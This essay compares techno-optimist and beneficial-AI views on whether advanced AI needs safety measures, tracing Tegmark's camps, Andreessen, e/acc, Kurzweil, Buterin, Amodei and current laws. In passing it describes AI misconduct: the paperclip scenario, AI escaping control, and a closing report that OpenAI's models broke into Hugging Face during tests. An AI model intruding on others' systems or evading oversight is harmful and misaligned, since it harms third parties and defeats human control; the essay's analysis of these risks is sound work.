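# Techno-optimists and beneficial-AI researchers on whether advanced AI needs safety measures

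## What do "techno-optimist" and "beneficial AI" mean, and where did the split begin?

Techno-optimism is the view that technological progress is the main source of human welfare, and that society should by default speed it up or at least not hold it back. Beneficial AI is a research tradition that took its name around 2015. Its members hold that advanced AI can be very good for people, but only if somebody works to make it so. Both groups expect AI to help against disease and poverty, and few people in either want to give the technology up. They disagree about safety measures, which are deliberate technical, corporate or legal steps to lower the chance that an AI system causes serious harm. Examples include a test before release, a law that requires the test, and a company's decision to train its next model more slowly.

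Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed skilled people across most cognitive work, together with the systems that lead up to them. The most capable general models at any given time are called frontier models. Much of the literature instead uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AGI debates, begins by observing that the term has no agreed definition. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist whose book *Life 3.0* supplied much of the vocabulary for this dispute, defines AGI strictly. According to a reader's notes on the book (sive.rs, *Life 3.0*), AGI is the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as humans, and superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond the human level. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, require only that a system match or surpass people across a range of tasks.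 The same forecaster could therefore predict AGI by 2030 under the looser definition but not under the stricter one.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody checks. The concern is more about competence than malice. Undark's *In 'Life 3.0,' Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia* retells philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard illustration, in which a superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible kills people because their atoms are useful for more paper clips. Tegmark's own example, in the notes at sive.rs, is an engineer who bears ants no ill will but is in charge of a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill.

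An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The term doesn't cover a disaster that kills millions but leaves the survivors able to rebuild. Many safety measures have nothing to do with existential catastrophes, but some researchers want precautions in place before anything has gone wrong because one could occur.

### Tegmark's three camps

Tegmark published *Life 3.0* in August 2017. *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, an excerpt in Scientific American, explains the title. Bacteria are Life 1.0, because evolution alone shapes their bodies and behaviour. Humans are Life 2.0, because they design much of their own "software" by learning but cannot redesign their bodies to any great extent. Life 3.0 would design its hardware too, and Tegmark reports that many researchers think it may arrive within the coming century.

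In a podcast interview recorded in Davey's *Transcript* (2017), Tegmark says leading AI researchers disagree on two basic questions: when superhuman general AI will arrive, if ever, and what will happen once machines pass the human level. Two short summaries of the book, Life Club's *Life 3.0 Summary and Review* and a set of notes titled *Max Tegmark*, describe the three resulting camps.

| Camp | Could superhuman AI arrive this century? | Does a good result need deliberate work? |
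|---|---|---|
| Digital utopians | Yes | No. Artificial life is a natural and welcome next step in evolution |
| Techno-skeptics | No, it is centuries away if it comes at all | Not now. Work on so remote a prospect is premature |
| Beneficial-AI movement | Yes, quite possibly | Yes, and the work should begin long before the machines exist |

Digital utopians and techno-skeptics therefore both advise people not to worry, though they hold opposite beliefs about AI. In a conversation about safety, they can seem to agree until someone asks when advanced AI will arrive.

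The scheme leaves some people out. Jordan, in *Thinking about Max Tegmark's Life 3.0*, notes that Tegmark steers between the utopians and the Luddites, who reject the technology outright. In the interview, Tegmark also mentions people who think machines will only ever be tools, never far beyond humans, and are therefore calm. Many present-day techno-optimists sound more like this last group than like the utopians, so "digital utopian" and "techno-optimist" overlap but are not synonyms. For instance, Marc Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* praises technology for the wealth and happiness it brings to people, which is different from welcoming a successor to them.

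"Techno-skeptic" also has more than one meaning. NDTV's *Techno-Sceptics' Objection Growing Louder* uses it for critics of the digital industry who think enthusiasm for gadgets obscures human needs. Tegmark's skeptics doubt that superhuman AI is coming soon, though some of them want plenty of safety work on the systems people already use. A critical review of the book in Communications of the ACM cites two such researchers, Walsh and Mitchell, who fear "super stupid machines" with bugs and biases that people trust too much. The review also borrows roboticist Rodney Brooks's objection that if an imagined technology is far enough from anything that exists, nobody knows its limits, and claims about it stop being falsifiable. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to confident predictions of doom and of abundance, so it supports the skeptics against both other camps and doesn't help settle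 the dispute between those two.

Views on timing have shifted since 2017. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) places at one end the researchers who expect larger versions of current systems, with AI helping in the research, to yield AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. The Turing Award laureate Yann LeCun disagrees, arguing that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind current chatbots, cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack world models, sensory grounding and the ability to plan. Economic skeptics may accept various technical dates but expect the economy to change in the 2040s or later. Even their range starts well within the century,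 so Tegmark's century mark now separates far fewer people than it did, though disagreement about outcomes has not narrowed in the same way.

Tegmark argued for starting safety work early even if superintelligence is decades away. He told his interviewer that if people will need certain answers in 30 years, finding them might take all 30. He also refused to separate distant risks from present ones, arguing that people who cannot build a laptop that behaves as intended have little hope of building a superintelligence that does.

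### A common ancestry

Hopes and worries about advanced AI come from the same speculation, and at first the same people held both. In 1965 I. J. Good, a former Bletchley Park codebreaker, wrote that the first ultra-intelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. A hostile New Left Review essay on Tegmark's book quotes the line. Optimists have mostly taken up Good's prediction, while safety researchers have mostly taken up his condition about control.

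Fisher and Severini's history continues with Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, who argued in 1983 that a "technological singularity", a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before, was bound to come. Ten years later he named three forces that would bring it about: steadily accelerating technology, machines that build smarter machines, and people's desire to get there before their rivals. The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to turn this expectation into a law. He conceded that any single technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-curve, but argued that each builds on those before it, so the succession as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He dated the Singularity to the mid-2040s and called it humanity's destiny. Bostrom made a weaker claim, which depended on present trends continuing and superintelligence proving feasible. He thought both were likely but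 not certain.

Not everyone who believed the Singularity was inevitable was a utopian. Vinge thought it was coming but feared that humanity might not survive it.

In the 1990s much of this discussion took place on the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist circle around the philosopher Max More that championed open-ended progress through technology. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky both took part. Yudkowsky, who later coined the term "friendly AI" for superintelligence that reliably acts on human values, switched camps after co-founding the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of advanced AI. Within a few years he had turned the institute towards making such AI safe.

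Some critics conclude from this ancestry that the two camps are really one. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group transhumanists, Extropians, Singularitarians and several later movements under the acronym TESCREAL and treat them as an interconnected bundle of ideologies. *Unsocial Intelligence* lists their work among critiques that risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. The shared origin is real, but it does little to settle whether a given developer should have to test a given model, and the groups that grew out of the list now publicly oppose one another on such questions.

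The disagreement reached a wider public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, responded to Kurzweil's forecasts with an essay in *Wired*. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could produce things that copy themselves and that no one can control. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should choose not to pursue the most dangerous kinds of knowledge. Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real, but replied that broad relinquishment would forfeit the benefits and drive the work underground. He thought it would be better to build defences.

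Later beneficial-AI researchers shared Joy's worry but mostly dropped his remedy of relinquishment. According to the notes at sive.rs, Tegmark thought that only a global totalitarian state could enforce broad relinquishment, because any nation or group that defected would gain wealth and power over the rest. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, lists the twelve futures that Tegmark sketched. In two of them, people deliberately prevent superintelligence, one through an Orwellian surveillance state and the other through a return to pre-technological life in the style of the Amish.

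### Musk and Page

Tegmark introduced the utopian position with a quarrel between two friends, Elon Musk and the Google co-founder Larry Page. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* essay, draws on *Life 3.0* for Page's argument that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that restraining digital minds would be wrong. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, which follows Walter Isaacson's biography, reports Musk's argument that without safeguards, AI systems might replace humans entirely. Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital beings, and Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) repeats Musk's answer that yes, he was pro-human.

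The accounts disagree about when this happened. Isaacson places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013. International Business Times UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist' Who Prefers Humans*, following the *New York Times*, places it at Musk's 44th birthday in the Napa Valley in 2015, and the *Journal* essay gives 2017. The two men may well have had the argument more than once. Isaacson got at least part of his version from Musk, so there is reason to be careful with the wording. There is less reason to doubt the substance, since the reports agree on who wanted safeguards and who did not.

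Fortune (2023), citing Isaacson, reports that Musk urged Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, not to sell to Google, arguing that Page should not control the future of AI. Google still bought DeepMind in 2014, for $500 million. Musk later recruited the scientist Ilya Sutskever from Google to OpenAI, which ended Musk's friendship with Page.

### From Puerto Rico to the extinction statement

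In March 2014, Tegmark and four others founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico. Signatories of an open letter that came out of the meeting called for research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", meaning that they do what people want. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

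A longer agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), accompanied the letter. Its technical part covers four topics: verification (whether the developers built the system correctly), validity (whether they built the right system), security (whether outsiders can manipulate it) and control (whether people can still correct it once it is running). Much of this is ordinary engineering, and none of it requires slowing AI development. Some people still called the agenda "anti-AI", a label that Russell and colleagues "vigorously contest". They wrote that the pitfalls deserved study because success in AI could bring unprecedented benefits.

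Sources disagree on how well the letter represented the field. Mountain Beltway's *Life 3.0, by Max Tegmark*, a friendly reader's review, credits the institute's conferences with "a kind of consensus". But *When Machines Run Amok*, the *Wall Street Journal*'s review of the book, says that many computer scientists fiercely resisted the idea that a superintelligence could run amok, and that critics had attacked people who took it seriously as Luddites. The New Left Review essay adds that the movement grew up among physicists, philosophers and rich industrialists rather than worried engineers in machine-learning laboratories. The movement's sources of funding give this account some support, but it does not fit Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook.

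The institute held its next conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, with more than 100 participants from AI research, economics, law, ethics and philosophy. They agreed on 23 principles, which 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people later signed. The first principle is that AI research should aim to create beneficial intelligence, not undirected intelligence. Under others, developers should cooperate so that a race does not lead them to cut corners on safety, and should put strict controls on any system that can improve itself. The principles are not binding, and companies gave up nothing by signing them in 2017.

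In March 2023 the institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in computer science, signed it the month he left Google. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, and went on building frontier models. The beneficial-AI tradition therefore includes people who want a slower pace and people who do not, and one cannot tell which view a person holds from the fact that they signed the May statement.

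Within two weeks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had cited the warning in support of global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini object that he presented it as the uniform judgement of experts, when experts disagreed about the danger and about whether AGI would transform society at all. Andreessen published his manifesto the same year, and effective accelerationism (e/acc) gained wide attention. Members of this online movement want developers to build AI as fast as possible.

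By 2017 the two sides agreed on more than their slogans suggested. Tegmark told an interviewer that year that machines smarter than people in every way would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that he was an optimist. He described his view as "mindful optimism", a phrase he borrowed from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson for the belief that a great future is possible if people plan and work for it, but won't arrive regardless of what they do. A techno-optimist expects much the same benefits but thinks they will come by default, through competition, customers and ordinary repair after failure, as they did with earlier technologies.

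## What do techno-optimists believe about AI, and how do they differ among themselves?

Techno-optimists believe that technology makes people better off, but for different reasons, and those reasons strongly influence their views on safety measures. Marc Andreessen trusts markets, the founders of effective accelerationism appeal to thermodynamics, and Ray Kurzweil extrapolates from a long trend. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also expect very large benefits, but only if people take precautions.

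### Andreessen and the market

Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which backs AI companies, so he has money in the industry he defends. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that everything good comes from economic growth, which can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can keep growth going indefinitely. Technology, in his account, needs intelligence to produce ideas and energy to carry them out. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" because it adds to the supply of intelligence, and he believes any slowdown in its development would lead to preventable deaths.

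To argue that nobody should steer AI, Andreessen draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that knowledge about what people want and can make is scattered among buyers and sellers, so a central planner always knows too little. Andreessen also cites an estimate by another economist, William Nordhaus, that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, while the other 98% goes to everyone else. He concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1.

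In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published four months before the manifesto, Andreessen (2023) considers five common fears about AI and rejects four: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, or cause crippling inequality. On inequality, he argues that the owner of a technology gets richest by selling it to as many people as possible. Carmakers and phone makers cut their prices until they reached a mass market, and he expects AI companies to do the same out of greed.

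Andreessen relies on a textbook argument about jobs. When a machine raises output, prices fall, customers spend the savings on other things, and the businesses that supply those things hire the displaced workers. He applies this even to AI replacing all existing human labour. Prices would drop to almost nothing, he argues, demand would soar, and entrepreneurs would employ people and AI together to meet it. If AI then took over the new work too, the cycle would repeat. In the manifesto he supports this with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. The principle gives people a reason to trade with a superior producer but doesn't guarantee them a minimum income, so a person could have work in such an economy and still be poor.

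Andreessen accepts the fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He would prosecute crimes under existing law and use AI for defence. He wants governments to work with companies on cyberdefence, biological defence and hunting terrorists, and he proposes cryptographic signatures so that people can prove a video is real. These are safety measures in the broad sense, but he opposes restrictions on building AI. He thinks large companies and startups should build as fast as they can, open-source developers should face no regulatory barriers, and the United States and its allies should beat China. He also expects any rules to end up shielding the biggest companies from competitors.

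In his manifesto, Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and that these ideas go by names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". Risk management is an odd inclusion, because his own proposal to build defences against misuse is an example of it. He also lists monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, which many supporters of AI regulation dislike too. He is most critical of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. He blames it for the failure to build civilian nuclear power, which is his best historical example. President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and Andreessen argues that building them would have provided energy without carbon emissions.

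Marc Andreessen describes techno-optimism as a material philosophy, not a political one, and denies that it is utopian. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejects both claims. Meyer is plainly right about politics, since a demand that the state leave an industry alone is a political demand.

Andreessen's weakest premise is that AI has no goals. He calls the idea that AI might decide to kill people a category error, arguing that AI is mathematics and code, not something evolution has shaped to fight for survival, and so has no more goals than a toaster. But the danger that beneficial-AI researchers describe doesn't depend on life or malice. A chess program isn't alive, and it still beats nearly everyone who plays it. Andreessen also expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", and a faulty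 control layer could do enormous damage without wanting anything. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated the essay page by page, noticed that Andreessen calls AI tutors infinitely compassionate when listing benefits but calls AI mere code when discussing dangers.

The Nordhaus estimate also gives limited reassurance about harms, because it concerns who receives a technology's benefits. If most of a technology's effects reach people other than its maker, most of its harms may too, and the company has little commercial reason to prevent those harms. Economists usually treat this as a case for liability or regulation, and Andreessen doesn't address it.

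His firm still promotes these essays. On 1 January 2026 it re-posted a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto. It has also re-released a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), with a summary that repeats his view that fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced.

### Effective accelerationism and the "will of the universe"

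Andreessen ends the manifesto with a list of "patron saints" that begins with the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord, who helped found effective accelerationism (e/acc). Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he introduced the movement in a tweet in May 2022. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who had Verdon on his podcast, presents e/acc as a cultural counterforce to "doomers" and to advocates of degrowth, a deliberate shrinking of the economy.

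Two months after the tweet, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) drew political conclusions from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their argument was roughly as follows.

1. Matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more of that energy and turn it into entropy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Living things are such forms, and evolution favours the ones that copy themselves best.
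3. Intelligence is a faster version of the same process, because it lets an organism find new resources within its own lifetime.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources to the most useful of them, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
5. People should help this process along, and should leave markets free to discover what a new technology is good for.

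The first step carries the others, and *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the physics, likewise places it at the core of the movement. Beff Jezos and bayeslord derive from a theorem of statistical physics the claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. The best-known form of the theorem, due to Gavin Crooks, compares a process with the same process run backwards:

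P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(S/k)

Here S is the entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant, a very small number. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore almost impossible to undo, which is why a broken egg stays broken. But the formula only compares a change with its own reversal. Which of two different futures is more likely also depends on how quickly matter can reach each of them, and the formula doesn't include that. So the theorem is sound, but it doesn't establish that the universe favours civilisations with more AI.

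The political argument in the last step draws on a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, who showed that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Beff Jezos and bayeslord infer that regulators who suppress variety also suppress progress. The analogy works well for software startups, where failures close and others copy the successes, but it works badly when a single failure can kill everyone, because an extinct population has no variance left to select from. The two camps disagree about whether advanced AI could fail in that way, and Fisher's theorem can't settle that question.

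The founders also have a better argument, which doesn't depend on physics. They say that regulators see only part of an economy, receive their information late and work with simple models of a chaotic system. Regulators' interventions therefore often go wrong, and a mistake at the top of a hierarchy spreads to everything below it. Hayek made a similar argument about planners. A reader who doesn't believe that the universe has a will can still accept this argument and conclude that AI rules should be few and flexible.

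The weakest premise is that whatever the universe tends towards is good. Even if matter does tend towards more intelligence and more energy use, that does not make the result good. A reader commenting on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. The doctor may be right about the biology, but nobody would accept that as a reason to withhold treatment. A defender of e/acc could reply that resisting the universe is futile. But if it were, the process would not need a movement to accelerate it, and if people can slow it down, they still have to decide whether they should.

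The founders accept in their notes that AI may succeed humans. They declare no particular allegiance to biology as the carrier of intelligence, and they compare the wish to keep intelligence human to the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. Verdon counts himself among the "post-humanists", who think consciousness must move to non-biological hardware to reach the stars. Larry Page would have agreed with much of this when he quarrelled with Elon Musk. The founders also write that nobody need fear a future of intelligent machines with no inner experience, because evolution would favour conscious ones, but they assume this without showing it. If they are wrong, the future they describe could have all the growth they hope for but no conscious beings to enjoy it.

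Not everyone who identifies with e/acc shares these views. The founders attribute post-humanism only to "parts of" the movement. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a post on the Turing Church blog, praises e/acc for its libertarian streak and for reviving topics from the Extropian mailing lists, such as space expansion and mind uploading, although the blogger says he is more moderate in practice. Andreessen, who honours the founders as saints, insists that technology works for people and calls the market economy perhaps the most pro-human thing there is. E/acc supporters who want machines to serve people can oppose the same bill as those who are content for machines to replace people, which may be why the difference seldom comes up.

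### Kurzweil's exponential

Kurzweil is optimistic because he sees an exponential trend running through successive technologies, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. Andreessen summarizes the law as technological advances feeding on themselves and so increasing the rate of further advance.

The one-sentence version is weaker than it sounds, as a little algebra makes clear. Let T be the level of technology, and suppose that it improves at the rate

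dT/dt = kT^p

where k and p are positive constants. For any positive p, better technology speeds up further advance, so the sentence is true. If p equals 1, technology grows exponentially, as Kurzweil holds. If p is one half, T eventually grows only with the square of time. Each year still brings a larger gain than the year before, but the percentage gain keeps shrinking. If p is 2, T becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematician's sense. All three futures fit the statement that progress feeds on itself, and they call for very different amounts of preparation.

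Past data can help estimate p for the past, but AI that does research might raise it, and slow experiments or scarce data might lower it. The claim that the trend will continue is therefore a forecast. Andreessen partly concedes this when he writes that accelerationists must work "to ensure the fulfillment" of the law, since a law of nature would hold without their work.

Kurzweil's other main belief is that people will merge with machines. He expects people to extend their brains with computing until the distinction between the two no longer matters, and he subtitled his 2024 book *When We Merge with AI*. If he is right, people will become the superintelligence rather than face it as a rival species. The view of e/acc's founders, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, can look similar, but they regard attachment to the human form as a limitation, whereas Kurzweil wants human beings to continue in an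 enhanced form.

Kurzweil's proposed merger of humans and machines protects people only if it arrives in time, which is the most doubtful part of his case. Engineers can improve software within weeks, but a brain implant needs long human trials, surgery and willing users. Machines may therefore surpass unaided people years before anyone can merge with them, and in those years people would depend on the safety measures they had already taken. Kurzweil has never denied that advanced technology is dangerous. He answered Bill Joy by arguing that people should build defences instead of giving up research, a position that allows for safety measures more than Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster does.

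### Optimism with conditions

Buterin built his position around the idea of defence. Fortune (2023) presented his 10,000-word essay *My techno-optimism*, published that November, as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. In one section heading, Buterin claims that technology is amazing and that delaying it has very high costs. Andreessen would agree with that. In the next heading, Buterin states that AI is fundamentally different from other technology and deserves unusual caution. He keeps the optimists' values, including their dislike of central control, but his premise about AI leads him to a different conclusion about safety measures.

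In remarks quoted by Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, he complained that both camps had too many plans to save the world by giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best.

Buterin's alternative is defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for technology that shifts the balance from attack towards defence without giving more power to a central authority. Air filters easily meet both requirements, since they protect everyone in a room and are of little use to an attacker. So do open-source vaccines and formal verification, in which programmers prove mathematically that software behaves as they intended. A system of wearable cameras that watches everyone for signs of terrorism might prevent attacks, but it fails the second requirement because it gives a central authority more power. Buterin thinks the two requirements are connected because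 small communities can protect themselves when defence is easy, as the Swiss have done, whereas people fight until the strongest party rules when attack is easy.

He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers can recognise the new virus a day after scientists sequence it. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Because buildings already filter their air heavily, these steps are enough to bring the number of people each patient infects below one. The outbreak dies away within two months without a lockdown, although the virus could have been five times worse than Covid.

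The test gives less guidance about AI. A model that finds flaws in software helps criminals exploit them as much as it helps engineers repair them. Whether it favours defence depends on who gets it first and how quickly everyone else installs the repairs, so the answer can change from month to month. Buterin partly avoids this problem by looking at how people design AI. He prefers tools that respond constantly to a user over highly autonomous agents, and he hopes human brains and machines will eventually be closely coupled. This resembles Kurzweil's merger, except that Buterin thinks people will have to choose it over easier paths.

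Critics from the AI safety community told Buterin that defences take decades to develop and that advanced AI might arrive sooner. If general AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, they argued, speeding up good technology is not enough, and somebody must also slow down dangerous technology. Buterin called this the most compelling objection to his first essay. In January 2025 he replied by considering which regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence were perhaps five years away.

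Buterin was wary of rules tied to current technology. SB-1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required safety testing for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin thought critics were wrong to call it a threat to open source, because hardly any open models cost that much. But he pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had since trained a leading model for about $6 million, which made the threshold look arbitrary. He also expects governments to exempt their militaries from AI rules, and he considers militaries the most likely source of a catastrophe.

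He therefore prefers legal liability, which doesn't depend on how anyone builds a model. In his view, users should be liable first, because they decide what to do with the AI. But many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so the companies that develop and deploy the AI should be liable too. He also suggests making the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks liable for the damage, which would give anyone who runs a computer network or a biology laboratory a financial reason to secure it.

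If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that lets it run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Each signature would apply to all devices or none, so the bodies could not keep only one army's machines running. Consumer laptops would be exempt. Buterin also wants any limits to bind every country equally, which conflicts with "We win, they lose," Andreessen's slogan for the contest with China.

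This is an awkward proposal for someone who distrusts central power, because any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI computing by withholding its signature. Buterin admits that both measures have holes. He calls them stopgaps because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. He wants to use the extra time to build defences, and his case assumes they would be ready by the time it ran out.

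Amodei envisions even greater benefits than Buterin does. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) suggests that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into 5 to 10 years, including cures for most diseases. He defines powerful AI, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", as a model that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields, works alone for days or weeks on a task, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

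He bases his estimate on how much extra intelligence would help in each field and what else limits progress. In biology, he thinks roughly one major discovery a year, such as the CRISPR method of editing genes, drives more than half of all progress. He argues that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, fitting a hundred years of them into ten. He cites as evidence that the same few people make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters, and that many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool.

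This evidence is only suggestive. Scientists who succeed once get better laboratories and more money, which would also produce repeat winners, and the clue that mattered is easy to spot in hindsight. Still, Amodei is more careful than Kurzweil about limits. He notes that cells grow at their own speed, experiments often have to be done in sequence, some systems are chaotic, and human trials take years. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days, and these bottlenecks are also good reasons to doubt that progress must stay exponential.

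He shares several of Andreessen's complaints. He thinks clinical trials involve needless bureaucracy, and he lists nuclear power among the technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. Yet he spends most of his public effort on risks, because he thinks they depend on what people do, whereas market forces will deliver the basic technology and many of its benefits whatever he says. He calls those risks the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future. A techno-optimist who believed that would have a selfish reason to want safeguards, since a catastrophe would deprive everyone of the benefits.

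Andreessen doesn't believe that AI's benefits are nearly inevitable, because he thinks AI will save lives only "if we let it". If Amodei is right that they are, regulators can do them little harm, and it makes sense to concentrate on the risks. But his premise looks weak, because nuclear power was also useful and profitable, and on his own account fear and regulation greatly reduced what it achieved. Amodei can answer that AI is easier to copy and has far more money behind it. Even so, his argument works best for safeguards that cause little delay, and it needs more support as the delay grows.

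Amodei has since published a companion essay about the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing it in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, finds it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier view that people should minimise the dangers while getting as much of the benefit as they can.

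## Which safety measures do researchers ask for, and which are in force?

By December 2026, a few American states had passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. No federal law required developers to slow down or to pass a safety test before releasing a model. The European Union had stronger powers, but developers didn't need permission to release a model there either. Most measures stronger than these existed only as bills, petitions or voluntary promises.

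| Measure | What a developer must do | Harm it targets | Who asks for it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | State which dangers it checks for and how it will respond | Dangers that outsiders learn about too late | Most safety researchers, several large developers | Law in California; New York's law starts in January 2027; Illinois has enacted one |
| Testing before release | Check whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, or escape control | Release of a model whose dangers nobody has looked for | Safety researchers, Anthropic | Law in the EU for the largest models; voluntary federal review in the US |
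| Outside audits, embedded evaluators | Let independent people inspect its models and daily practice | Companies marking their own work | Anthropic, OpenAI, many researchers | Mostly voluntary in the US; federal bills pending |
| Incident reports, whistleblower protection | Tell the authorities about serious failures and leave staff free to speak | Hidden failures that others then repeat | Most safety researchers | Law in California and the EU |
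| Liability | Pay for harm that it carelessly causes | Harm whose cost falls on other people | Vitalik Buterin; Dario Amodei, alongside regulation | Ordinary negligence law |
| Licensing above a compute threshold | Get permission before releasing or training a very large model | Release of a model that skipped or failed its tests | Sam Altman in 2023; Amodei in a looser form | No such law in the US or EU |
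| Limits on open-weight release | Keep a dangerous model's parameters private | Misuse that nobody can undo | Geoffrey Hinton, among others | No US statute |
| Pacing | Slow its capability work until safety work catches up | Progress too fast for people to check | Amodei, Altman | Short voluntary delays |
| Moratorium | Stop trying to build superintelligence | Existential catastrophe | Max Tegmark, Eliezer Yudkowsky | A bill in Congress |

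### Publishing, testing and reporting

Safety policies began as voluntary promises. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes one of them, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company adds safeguards as its models reach set levels of capability and risk. OpenAI has a comparable policy. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI pledged to pause development at the "critical" risk level until it had better controls.

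A company can rewrite such a promise at any time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei sees this as an advantage. He reports that rigid lists of requirements have gone wrong several times inside Anthropic. Items that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can correct its own policy much faster than legislators can correct a law. But it can also drop a promise that has become expensive, which is the usual argument for legislation.

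California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earns more than $500 million a year must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and it may not punish employees who warn about such risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. Amodei says Anthropic supported all three because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, and legislators could later use what companies disclosed to write narrower rules.

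Disclosure helps only if someone can tell a good report from a bad one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which he takes as a sign that a company may give the state one document and work from another. Incident reporting is limited too, because companies can report only what they notice. Nolan reports that when OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

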